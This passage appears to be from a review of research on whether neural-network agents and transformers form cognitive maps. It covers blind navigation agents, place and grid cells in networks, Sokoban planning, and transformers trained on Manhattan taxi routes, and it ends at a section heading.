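Wijmans and colleagues then trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the explorer's final memory, showing which areas within 2.5 metres of the explorer's path were open. The score was the area where the drawing and the true plan overlapped, divided by the total area that either covered. It averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from the network with random weights. That network served as a control because entrainment alone can make a network's states decodable.

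When the explorer had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, though the explorer may never have touched the second one. The decoder had trained on many true floor plans, so it could have learned that houses have corridors and added the wall on that basis. The researchers accept that the explorer's memory is necessary for these predictions but not sufficient.

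Another decoder estimated the explorer's earlier positions. For positions 100 steps in the past, it was off by about one metre on average, compared with 3.2 metres when given a memory from a different journey. It was less accurate for positions on excursions. The researchers conclude that the explorer forgets these detours and that its map depends on its task. This would help explain the recipients' shortcuts, since a recipient can hardly repeat a detour that the memory doesn't record.

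Forgetting side rooms also counts against reading the explorer's memory as a general map of the house. A rat that wandered into a side room on its way to food might want to return there later for water. An explorer that has lost its record of the side room could not pass this kind of latent-learning test. Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks mostly fail to learn what they have no present use for, which predicts such a failure. The transplant experiment doesn't test this prediction, because the recipients only travelled between S and T.

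### Which agent uses the information

The experiments so far support different conclusions about different agents.

| Experiment | What it shows about the memory | Who uses the information |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening the memory | It contains something useful from hundreds of steps back | The explorer |
| Transplanting the memory | It contains a route or layout | The recipient |
| Decoding a floor plan | It contains some of the layout | The decoder |
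| Decoding past positions | It contains much of the path, but less of the detours | The decoder |

None of these experiments shows directly that the explorer steers by a stored layout. It never acts on the final memory that the recipient inherits, because its journey is over by then. The explorer probably uses some of the same information on the way. Storing it would not otherwise have improved the explorer's performance in training, and shortening the memory makes the explorer worse at its task. A researcher could test this by altering the memory mid-journey to record a wall where there is none, then seeing whether the explorer walks around it.

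Information about collisions is easier to find. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory, detected with 98% accuracy whether the last move had hit something. Ten of those numbers were enough for 96% accuracy. An agent that follows walls by bumping into them would need this information, but the researchers did not change those ten numbers to test whether the agent would stop following walls.

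Wijmans and colleagues define a map as "a spatial representation of the environment that enables intelligent navigation behavior like taking shortcuts". By this definition, any spatial representation that enables shortcuts is a map, whatever its format. They are more careful with the term "cognitive map", saying that it "is debated" whether it differs from "map" and that their findings "do not fully cover" what O'Keefe and Nadel meant by it. O'Keefe and Nadel's stricter concept requires an agent to reach its goal from any starting place without being given its location, whereas the agents in this study always receive their location from a sensor. Wijmans and colleagues also make no claim about how the network stores the information. In the main text, they are less guarded and suggest that cognitive maps may be a "natural solution" to the problem of navigation.

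In the loose sense used here, the explorer's memory seems to qualify as a map. It relates places in the house to one another, and the memory stored by the time the explorer reaches T can guide an agent starting at S. But the evidence is good only for a narrow map that covers the surroundings of one journey.

### Agents that can see

The blind agents are a favourable case for finding maps, because the researchers deliberately removed the alternatives to a map. They repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera and got mixed results. Its memory scored slightly lower than that of a network with random weights on the overlap score (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). Yet agents with cameras take much more efficient paths than blind ones.

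Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a map emerges only when the task has no easier solution. They add that a sighted agent might store a sparse graph of places and use its camera to fill in the details. The sighted agent navigates better than the blind one, but the map in its memory is harder to read. Under either explanation, this casts doubt on the idea that good navigation reveals a detailed internal map.

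Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) had more success with a sighted robot in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*. They trained the robot's network in simulation and then had the robot drive around a real building. They could decode from the network's memory an accurate plan of the three-by-three-metre area around the robot. The plan is centred on the robot and moves with it, and the robot's sensors cover much of the area, so the result could reflect recent perception more than a stored map.

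Janny and colleagues also erased the robot's memory every three seconds, which cut its success rate from 100% to 75%. The robot lost track of where it had already been and got stuck. But each condition had at most 20 runs, and the robot also needed its memory cleared once, about two metres from the goal. Without that, it succeeded only 40% of the time, apparently because it tended to stop too soon. The researchers found signs of plans for the next few seconds but no evidence of correct long-term plans. The robot sometimes committed to a route that a person would quickly have seen was hopeless.

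*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) adapts a shortcut test designed for people. In the original test, people learn a route around a maze, and researchers then count how often they cut through the middle to find objects. The agents saw the colours and distances of the walls and had to reach one corner of a maze. A gap on the shorter route was open in some training runs, and a purple wall closed it in the others.

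Agents that found the gap open in 10% of their training runs eventually used it about half the time when it was open. Those that found it open in at least 30% used it almost always. These agents had practised the shortcut, so the experiment is not a test of Tolman's kind. But it does show that using a shortcut can depend strongly on an agent's history, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions when an agent fails to take one.

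Liu and Borisyuk also found that the network's states on the way to the gap differed from its states on the way to the longer entrance, even where the trips overlapped in space. This difference grew with training, even when they fed every network the same recorded series of actions, so it didn't just reflect changes in behaviour. The networks therefore learned to separate the two kinds of trip. But those trips also differ in the agent's heading and in what it has just seen, so the states may record the recent past rather than a plan.

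### Plans in model-free agents

All these agents learned by model-free methods, but they can still have a map or a plan, because "model-free" describes the training method. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and it neither builds nor uses a model of the environment. The Q-learner in the earlier mazes had no model either, because it stored only action values. A recurrent network, however, has thousands of internal numbers with no assigned meaning, and training can put them to any use that increases reward. The blind explorer learns about a new house by updating its memory, after training has stopped and its weights are fixed.

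Training need not produce a map, though. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied model-free agents that had to find food and water and avoid predators in a large simulated landscape, seeing only a small part of it at a time. The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to food patches they had found. The researchers could decode an agent's position relative to the start, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, from its network's state. They take this as evidence of memory and planning without an explicit world model.

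However, these networks had also been trained to report their own position. Without that training, their position could be decoded no better than chance, and they did worse in large arenas, so reward alone had not produced a usable record of position. The blind agents did not have this problem because their sensor gave them their position at every step.

The decoding of future positions is weaker evidence for planning than it seems. An agent near the edge of an arena can only move along the edge or inwards, and these agents often went back to where they had started. A decoder can therefore use an agent's current position to predict something about where it will go, even if the agent has no plan.

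Better evidence for plans comes from a puzzle game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of squares and walls. Some pushes can't be undone, so a careless move may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square.

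The researchers trained linear decoders to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The decoders did far better with the network's memory than with the board alone. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves before starting, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still computing them.

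They then changed the plans. In 200 specially designed puzzles, the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. Each decoder had learned a direction in the memory that corresponds to a particular reading. The researchers added that direction to the numbers for a square:

new state = old state + direction for the desired reading

The researchers added the direction for "the player will never step here" on the short path, and the direction for stepping onto the long path at its start. The player then solved the puzzle by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network was altered. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of cases, with wide variation. A similar change to the plan for a box sent the box the long way round in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 31% for random directions.

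This experiment shows that the network acts on the information the decoders read. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to guide its actions. The intervention is strong evidence that the agent's plans guide its actions. The evidence that it evaluates them comes mostly from examples in which the network seems to try a route, find it blocked and replace it.

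However, this experiment shows a plan rather than a map, because the researchers changed where the player would go, not where the network represented the walls. The whole board is also always in view, so the player never has to remember a place it can't see.

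## Place cells in networks that do not navigate

The blind agents and the Sokoban player had learned tasks for which a stored layout or a plan is useful, so a map-like state in such a network may have developed because it helped with the task. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested this explanation on networks that do not navigate. Some had learned to name the objects in photographs, and others had random connection weights and no training. Both kinds contained units that resemble the neurons in which neuroscientists have located the cognitive map.

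### The cells behind the cognitive map

Neuroscientists name these neurons after the circumstances in which they fire. Besides hippocampal place cells and head-direction cells, they include border cells, which fire near the edges of an enclosure. Researchers first described grid cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many locations, which form a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor.

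Together, these cells look like the parts of a map. Place cells mark the animal's position, head-direction cells serve as a compass, border cells mark the edges, and grid cells supply something like coordinates. A typical place cell fires at its location whichever way the animal approaches and whether or not the lights are on, so it seems to respond to the place rather than the view. Unlike points on a paper map, neighbouring place cells don't necessarily represent neighbouring places.

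Grid cells come in groups called modules, whose members share one lattice but are shifted relative to one another. Suppose a module has four cells, A to D, which fire in turn as an animal walks east along a corridor. Each step east moves the activity to the next cell, and from D back to A, so one rule is enough for path integration. Positions 0 and 4 activate the same cell in this module, but different cells in a second module of five cells, which repeats every five steps. The two together repeat only after 20 steps, so nine cells distinguish 20 places. In their review of theories about these cells, *If grid cells are the answer, what is the question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) consider this combination of capacity and easy updating the main reason brains have grid cells.

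### Views of a simulated laboratory

Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory with a square area in the middle, like the enclosures in which rats forage. They took 6,936 pictures, facing 24 directions at each of 289 locations on a 17-by-17 grid. They fed these views one at a time into VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks for object recognition, and into a vision transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about how images are organised. They tested each network with its trained weights and with random ones. None of the networks had a memory of earlier views or any influence on where the simulated agent went.

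To classify the units, Luo and colleagues took criteria from earlier research:

- A place unit has at least one field, a patch of the floor where it is active, that covers between 10 pixels of the activity map and half of the area.
- For head direction, they drew an arrow in each of the 24 directions, as long as the unit's average activity in that direction, and averaged the arrows. The longer the result, the stronger the unit's preference for one direction.
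- For borders, they compared a unit's activity within three grid steps of one wall with its activity away from all the walls. A score above 0.5 made it a border unit.

Many units in every type of network met at least one criterion. Most of these met more than one, and a large share responded to both place and direction.

Luo and colleagues also trained linear decoders on the units' activity to estimate the agent's position, heading and distance to the nearest wall. In the main comparison, the decoder learned from 30% of the locations and was tested on the rest. The researchers expressed position error as a fraction of the area's width. On this scale, always guessing the centre of such a grid gives an average error of roughly 0.4. All the networks, trained and untrained, beat both this strategy and random guessing on all three quantities. The untrained VGG-16 did somewhat worse than the trained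 one.

Finally, they ranked the units by their resemblance to each type of cell, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained a new decoder on the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they removed a large proportion of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units that the original decoder relied on most reduced accuracy more, but a new decoder could still estimate position from the remaining units.

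### How random weights can produce a place cell

A corridor with a lamp at one end makes these results less mysterious. Let s be the brightness the agent sees, which falls steadily from 1 at the lamp to 0 at the far end. Units in convolutional networks commonly add up their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. Three such units might compute

unit 1 = max(0, s − 0.8)
unit 2 = max(0, s − 0.5)
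unit 3 = max(0, s − 0.4 − 2 × unit 2)

Unit 1 is active only in the fifth of the corridor nearest the lamp, so it looks like a border cell. Unit 3 is active only in the middle fifth, where s is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it looks like a place cell. Random selection could have produced these weights, and a network with many thousands of random units will contain many units like these.

A fourth unit could output s unchanged. It would have no field, and neuroscientists would not give it a name, but a decoder could calculate the distance from the lamp as 1 − s. Deleting the units that look like border and place cells would not affect this decoder. The example requires only that the view change smoothly as the agent moves, which is also why Luo and colleagues expected to decode position from vision alone.

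### The reviewers' objections

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo and colleagues concluded that such cells are inevitable in any sufficiently complex system and superfluous to spatial cognition, and that the search for cell types "should now be relegated to history". The journal eLife, which publishes its reviews, called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. The three reviewers' objections varied widely in strength.

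The networks seem to have been free of spatial training, despite one suggestion that training the decoder to reduce its errors about position counted as spatial training. The decoder never changed the networks' weights, and the units were classified without it.

The objection that real cells have features the units lack is much stronger. Many of the cells found in rodents keep working in the dark. In the corridor, switching off the lamp sets s to 0 everywhere, and units 1 and 3 fall silent. When researchers move a prominent landmark, an animal's head-direction cells all rotate their preferred directions together, including cells that prefer directions facing away from the landmark. Separate detectors of visual features would not do that. The network's border units often seemed to respond to a wall seen from one particular angle, whereas many real border cells have no preferred direction.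 Only a small minority of units responded to place regardless of heading, and those would be the most convincing imitations. There were also no grid cells in the analysis.

A reviewer also pointed out that the criteria were looser than those researchers commonly apply to real neurons. The fact that an untrained network can meet them shows how loose they are. To show that real place cells are merely a by-product of vision, Luo and colleagues would have to measure the network's units and real neurons by the same standard and find no difference.

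The word "superfluous" is also a problem. Luo and colleagues trained a new decoder on the remaining units after each removal, so the experiment tested whether those units also carried information about position. In a shorter conference paper, they call the removals "lesions", but a lesion in an animal damages a system that has to keep working, and these networks had no spatial task to fail at. The reviewer wanted to see a network navigate with and without the units, and cited experiments from 2015 and 2020 that manipulated such cells in animals as evidence for the cells' role that does not depend on how they fire.

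Luo and colleagues replied that they had meant to provide a null hypothesis that anyone announcing a new type of cell should first rule out, not a model of the brain. They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision, vary the room and check whether the units' fields change with it as those of place cells do. The version on eLife's site is labeled "not revised", so these remain plans. The reply makes the paper's weaker claim more convincing, but a null hypothesis that wasn't meant to describe the brain can't show that the brain's place cells are unnecessary.

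A 2021 study comes closer to the test the reviewer wanted. In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues trained networks to do path integration and compared their units with 620 neurons from 12 mice. They then deleted units from a network and measured how much worse it did the task. Deleting grid and border units did little more harm than deleting units with no recognisable pattern, which supports Luo and colleagues' doubts about special cell types. But the best trained networks predicted the mouse neurons much better than control models did, including networks with untrained weights, so learning to keep track of position made the networks more like the brain.

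### Grid cells in networks that learn path integration

Grid cells seemed to appear because a task requires them. In 2018, two teams reported grid-like units in networks that had learned path integration. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found them in recurrent networks trained to turn a series of movements into coordinates, and Andrea Banino and colleagues found similar units inside a larger system that learned by reinforcement. But Cueva and Wei's lattices were often square instead of hexagonal, and later researchers suspected that Banino and colleagues' units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

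Ben Sorscher and colleagues got clearer hexagonal grids by having the network output the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. The shape they gave these place cells turned out to be decisive. A plain place cell has a single bump of activity, highest in the middle of its field. Sorscher and colleagues subtracted a broader bump from a narrow one, which leaves a peak surrounded by a shallow trough. One can describe either profile as a sum of waves. If k is 2π divided by a wave's length and σ is the width of a bump, the strength of each wave is

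plain bump: exp(−σ²k²/2)
difference of two bumps: exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

The plain bump has no preferred wavelength, because its strength simply falls as k rises from zero. The difference (for two bumps of equal volume) is zero at k = 0 and has its maximum where

k² = 4 ln(σ₂/σ₁) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

With widths of 10 and 20 centimetres, the strongest waves are about 65 centimetres long, and doubling both widths doubles that length. A network that has to reproduce these targets favours waves near that length, and the requirement that activity can't be negative favours combining them into a hexagonal lattice. The choice of targets therefore also sets the grid's scale.

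Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete focused on this dependence in a rebuttal known as "No Free Lunch". They argued that networks that learn path integration develop grid cells only with particular targets and settings, so the grids don't follow from the task. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and Schaeffer and colleagues answered twice more. Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings is a fatal objection, because the brain could have the right settings. They take the choice of targets more seriously, because real place cells fit the plain bump better than the difference of bumps, and many of the more realistic shapes produce no grids in this kind of network.

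Path integration does contribute something, though. Without it, the same targets produce lattices that are rotated by 30 degrees relative to one another. Adding it to the training aligns the lattices, as they are in a real module. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that theories can explain the main features of grid cells if they combine path integration, an accurate code for position and biological limits such as low firing rates. Only two of the theories they review yield several modules as the best solution. One is Dorrell's own, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but the other comes from Schaeffer's team, which had been the sharpest critic of the earlier results.

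More important for cognitive maps, the review also reports that the grid units in standard recurrent networks don't seem to do the path integration. The network can still integrate its path without them. Other units, whose fields form parallel bands, each track movement along one direction, and the network apparently builds the grids from these bands because the training targets reward grids. In mice, by contrast, removing a type of receptor from a region that includes the entorhinal cortex disrupted the grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and made the animals worse at path integration. Cells with the same pattern can therefore contribute to path integration in one system and be by-products in another.

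### Guest and Martin's charge of circularity

Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, argue that researchers put the cognitive map into the brain themselves and then claim to have found it there. Their title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who remarked that a recipe for a cake can't list a cake among its ingredients, not even a small one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

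1. Researchers choose a feature of the environment, such as the animal's position, and look for neural activity that correlates with it.
2. Such a correlation doesn't show that the system uses the activity, or that the activity means anything to it.
3. When researchers call the activity a map, they are therefore the ones who read it as a map.
4. An explanation of navigation has to say how the system makes and uses its map, without assuming an intelligent reader inside.
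5. So a map that researchers have found only by correlation does not explain navigation. It is one more thing to explain.

Guest and Martin support the second premise with the example of a brick in an outside wall. Its temperature and dampness correlate with the weather, but hardly anyone would say that the brick represents the weather. Luo's untrained networks are a far more complex example of the same kind. The researchers chose to look for position, trained the decoder on the true positions and applied labels that other researchers had devised for rats. They found place cells even though the networks had never learned to do anything.

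However, "circular" is not quite the right word for this. The decoder had to estimate positions that were not in its training data, and it would have failed in a dark room or one where every view was the same. The network did contain information about position, and the researchers could have supplied only the claim that it served as a map. The charge of circularity fits the dispute over grid cells more literally. There, the training targets were themselves simulated place cells, with a shape that favours a lattice, so the training for one part of the map relied on another part.

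The fourth premise repeats Gibson's question about who looks at the map in the head, which loses its force once researchers can specify how the system uses the map. Guest and Martin accept this in principle, and recommend that anyone who keeps the term "cognitive map" spell out the computations. But they also say that correlation can never justify a conclusion about how a brain represents, and that one thing in need of explanation can't explain another. The second claim is too strong, because boiling water explains why a kettle whistles, even to someone who can't explain boiling. Place cells could likewise help explain how a rat finds its way before anyone knows how the cells arise, provided the rat's behaviour depends on them.

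### Controls for decoding a map

An untrained network with the same design and inputs is a better baseline for decoding than chance. If position can be decoded as well from the untrained network as from the trained one, the decoder's success is not evidence that training produced a map. Wijmans and colleagues used this baseline, and their sighted agent failed to beat it on one of two measures. But a trained network may use information that random weights would also preserve, so failing this comparison doesn't prove that the network has no map.

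Removing the supposed map units tests whether an agent relies on them only if the researcher changes nothing else, lets the agent navigate, and compares the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of other units. A network may still navigate well without units it normally uses if it stores the same information elsewhere. An agent may also get lost because the removed units did something else it needed, such as recognising walls.

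An experimenter can also change what the units indicate instead of removing them. This allows specific predictions, as the two invented modules show. At position 0, the first cell of each module is active. If an experimenter shifts the activity by one cell in both modules, an animal that navigates by them should behave as if it were at position 1. If the experimenter shifts only the four-cell module, the active cells are those for position 5, so the animal should misjudge its position by five steps. Simply damaging its sense of place would not produce an error of exactly that size.

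## The street map inside a transformer trained on taxi routes

Researchers made this kind of precise change in a transformer that gives directions for taxis in Manhattan. When they altered its internal state to indicate a different intersection, the network chose the turn that would have been correct at that intersection. An earlier study had concluded from the same network's behaviour that it had no coherent map.

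### Learning a city from lists of turns

The earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trained transformers on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. It represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training route gave the origin, the destination, a list of moves such as "N NW NE", and an end marker. The transformers' only training task was to predict the next item in this sequence.

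The researchers made three sets of routes. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths between two points. The second contained 31 million paths that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

By the usual standards, all the networks did very well. Given pairs of places that had not occurred together in training, they produced legal routes at least 96% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of cases.

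Vafa and colleagues thought that checking one move at a time was too easy a test. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full. For any two different states of a system, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other, though that sequence may be long.

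They therefore devised two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two routes of equal length that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so any legal continuation of one is also a legal continuation of the other. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations of one route, using only moves the network gave a probability above 1%. They then checked whether the network also gave each of those moves a probability above 1% after the other route. If even one move did not pass, the pair failed.

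The distinction test takes routes that end in different states and compares the continuations the network accepts after each. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of all true distinctions that the network makes.

| Training routes | Next move legal | Position decoded | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
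| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks told different places apart almost perfectly, but it failed half the time on compression, which means treating two routes to the same place alike. When the test covered only the next move, the network scored 100% on compression.

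### Rebuilding the map from the routes

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 routes and followed each one on the real map until it used a street that did not exist. They then added a false street, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue for as long as possible. They limited the length of streets and the number that could leave an intersection.

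Even for the network trained on random walks, the resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To test whether a few random errors could explain this, the researchers mislabelled moves in correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

Finally, the researchers replaced some of the network's moves mid-route with other legal moves. Random detours used a legal move chosen at random, and adversarial detours used the legal move that the network assigned the lowest probability. The destination was always still reachable. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid, by how often they replaced a move.

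| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

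Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", and that this made them fragile. Detours sharply reduce the performance of the two networks trained on shortest paths. The network trained on random walks handles frequent detours, so the evidence that it lacks the true map comes mainly from the compression score and the drawing.

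Tolman's rats had to learn that part of the maze was closed, but in these detours every street stays open and the taxi only ends up somewhere the network had not chosen to go. An accurate, unchanging map would be enough to pass if the network could keep track of the taxi's position.

### Finding the intersections

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the large network trained on random walks. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each item in its input, 1,600 numbers in this case, and revises the list in each of its 48 layers. The researchers collected these lists from rides passing through an intersection, averaged them, and subtracted the average over all positions:

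direction for an intersection = average state there − average state everywhere

To read the taxi's position on a new ride, the researchers looked for the intersection whose average state was closest to the model's current state. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

They then tested whether the network acts on this information. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the same destination but requiring different moves to reach it. They let the taxi arrive at X and edited the state at layer 11:

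new state = old state − 1.5 × direction for X + 1.5 × direction for T

If the network gets its position from this part of its state, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 test scenes. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers used the directions of random intersections instead.

### Finding the streets

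A map also needs the connections between intersections, so Beckmann and colleagues looked for those too. They took a network state, averaged out the details of particular rides, and inserted the direction for one intersection. They then gave the network a move and checked which intersection's direction grew most. In 77% of 8,934 cases, it was the intersection that the move leads to on the real streets.

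They also trained eight linear decoders, one for each compass direction, to predict where each legal move from the taxi's current position would lead, including moves the taxi did not make. The decoders were right 89% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

Another decoder could read latitude and longitude from the directions for the intersections. At intersections left out of its training, it explained 98.8% of the variation in each coordinate, compared with 53% and 47% for an untrained network of the same design. Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses these coordinates.

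To choose among legal moves, the network relies on a part of its state called the goal compass, which indicates the direction of the destination. Setting the compass to a different direction sent the taxi that way, with a median error of 18 degrees over 12 moves. With the compass removed, 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached distant destinations 23% of the time instead of 94%.

The network therefore has a cognitive map in the loose sense, because its fixed weights relate intersections to one another regardless of where the taxi is. There is good but limited evidence that the network uses this map. Editing the position changes the next move, and the compass gives a general direction, but neither result shows that the network plans a route several streets ahead before the taxi sets off. A visitor who could see which streets left each junction and had an arrow pointing to the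 destination could cross much of Manhattan without planning that far ahead.

### Why a network with a good map makes illegal turns

The network computes its current position from the positions it has recently computed, rather than recalculating it from the whole list of moves. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those positions from its memory on rides of about 30 moves, they could decode the current intersection only 15% of the time instead of almost always. Erasing the information about past moves made little difference. A mistake about position can therefore affect later moves, though using the earlier positions often corrects it.

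The network makes mistakes because the directions it uses to represent intersections overlap. They overlap because most of the variation among the 4,516 directions the researchers found lies in only 244 dimensions. Each direction is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour.

Suppose the state extends 500 units in the direction for the true intersection. The neighbour then scores 500 × cos 48°, or about 335, so noise would have to favour it by about 165 to put it ahead. If the signal for the true intersection falls to 170 units, the neighbour scores about 114, and noise of about 56 is enough. Beckmann and colleagues measured signals this weak, and noise about this large, just before some of the network's illegal moves.

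The signal tends to collapse when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the rides used to draw the map, where they account for 57% of the illegal moves. Adversarial detours push the taxi into the same situation, because the least likely legal move usually leads away from the destination.

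Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions, so a move that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the true one.

This account is also consistent with the result of Vafa and colleagues' test with mislabelled moves. Their control rules out isolated slips by an otherwise perfect navigator, but not a navigator with a good map who is mistaken about where he is. His next moves may all make sense from the intersection where he thinks he is, and a program that draws a street to fit them will draw a nonexistent one.

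The compression test has a different problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. They decoded that intersection correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

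This is partly because the test is strict. If each move has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, and the 30 continuations average 50 moves, the pair has 1,500 chances to fail. If these are independent, the pair passes with a probability of 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%.

Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. The share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. On their run of the adversarial detour test, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains show the network can navigate better with the map it already has. But about three-quarters of the detour failures remained, so either the correction was too weak or something else also goes wrong. In some of the failures, the network stopped at the wrong place without making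 an illegal move.

### The networks trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other two networks, with much poorer results.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded reliably | 13% | 17% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where the position edit usually works | 15% | 17% | 94% |
| Streets decoded | 24% | 12% | 89% |
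| Intersections with all legal moves identified | 18% | 22% | 99% |
| Error when steering the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion seems much closer to the truth for these networks, which have a working compass but, as far as we can tell with these methods, only a poor map. The first network still finds the shortest route between most pairs of places it has never seen together, so good performance on a practical navigation task is weak evidence of an accurate map.

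The amount of training does not fully explain the difference. The network trained on noisy shortest paths went through its routes five times and processed more items in total than the one trained on random walks. Random walks, however, cover many streets that a sensible driver would avoid. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers trained on the board game Othello. A network trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

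Even here, the information may be present despite a low score. In a separate test on the shortest-path network, averaging states identified the intersection 54% of the time, while a trained linear decoder identified it 92% of the time. But the decoder's directions worked less well for editing the state, producing the expected move in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions.

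To test for streets, inserting an intersection and a move worked well in the large random-walk network, but in two smaller networks that navigate better, the correct next intersection was among the top five in only 40% and 17.5% of cases. Beckmann and colleagues think the artificial input no longer suits how these networks use past positions, and they prefer the decoders, which still recover the streets well. That is plausible, but it means relying on decoding for the connections between intersections, where evidence that the networks use the information is most needed.

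Passing or failing a detour test therefore does not show whether an agent has a map. An agent with an accurate map may fail because it loses its place on it, much as people in the virtual Sunburst maze could draw the layout but did not take the shortcut. An agent without a map can pass, as a Q-learner does with enough replay.

The same system can also improve at detours without learning a better map. One of the smaller networks trained on random walks succeeded in 77.5% of adversarial detours, compared with 63.1% for the large one. The researchers could decode intersections equally well from both, but the smaller network confused intersections about a third as often as the large one.

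### Training for a more consistent map

In ordinary training, a transformer has little reason to gather everything it knows about its position into one state, because it can look back at the whole list of moves. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a second task to supply that reason. A small extra network has to predict the transformer's own next state from its current state and the next move:

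predicted next state = f(current state, next move)

The transformer learns both to predict the next move and to produce states from which its own next state can be predicted. Teoh and colleagues prove that, if training succeeds perfectly at both tasks, each state contains everything in the past moves that helps to predict future ones. Tani's robot was trained in a similar way, but its network predicted its next sensory input instead of its own next state. After training, the transformer works without the extra network.

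They trained networks on the random walks through Manhattan, going through the routes six times instead of once. The new method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. When random detours replaced 75% of moves, it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. The map drawn from the network's routes still had false streets, but they were sparse and mostly local. The new method accounts for only part of the improvement over the 2024 results, because the ordinary network with longer training also did better than Vafa and colleagues' original. A network trained to predict eight moves ahead matched the new method on detours but not on compression.

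Teoh and colleagues did not study how the network's states are organised. Beckmann and colleagues did, and could decode 95% of the streets from the new network, compared with 82% from a network of the same size with ordinary training. The new network also got the taxi's position wrong less often under difficult conditions, in 0.24% of steps compared with 0.56%. The cleaner drawing may therefore reflect both a better record of the streets and fewer position errors. The two networks performed almost equally on adversarial detours, at 78.5% and 77.5%.

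### Maps that language models build from a prompt

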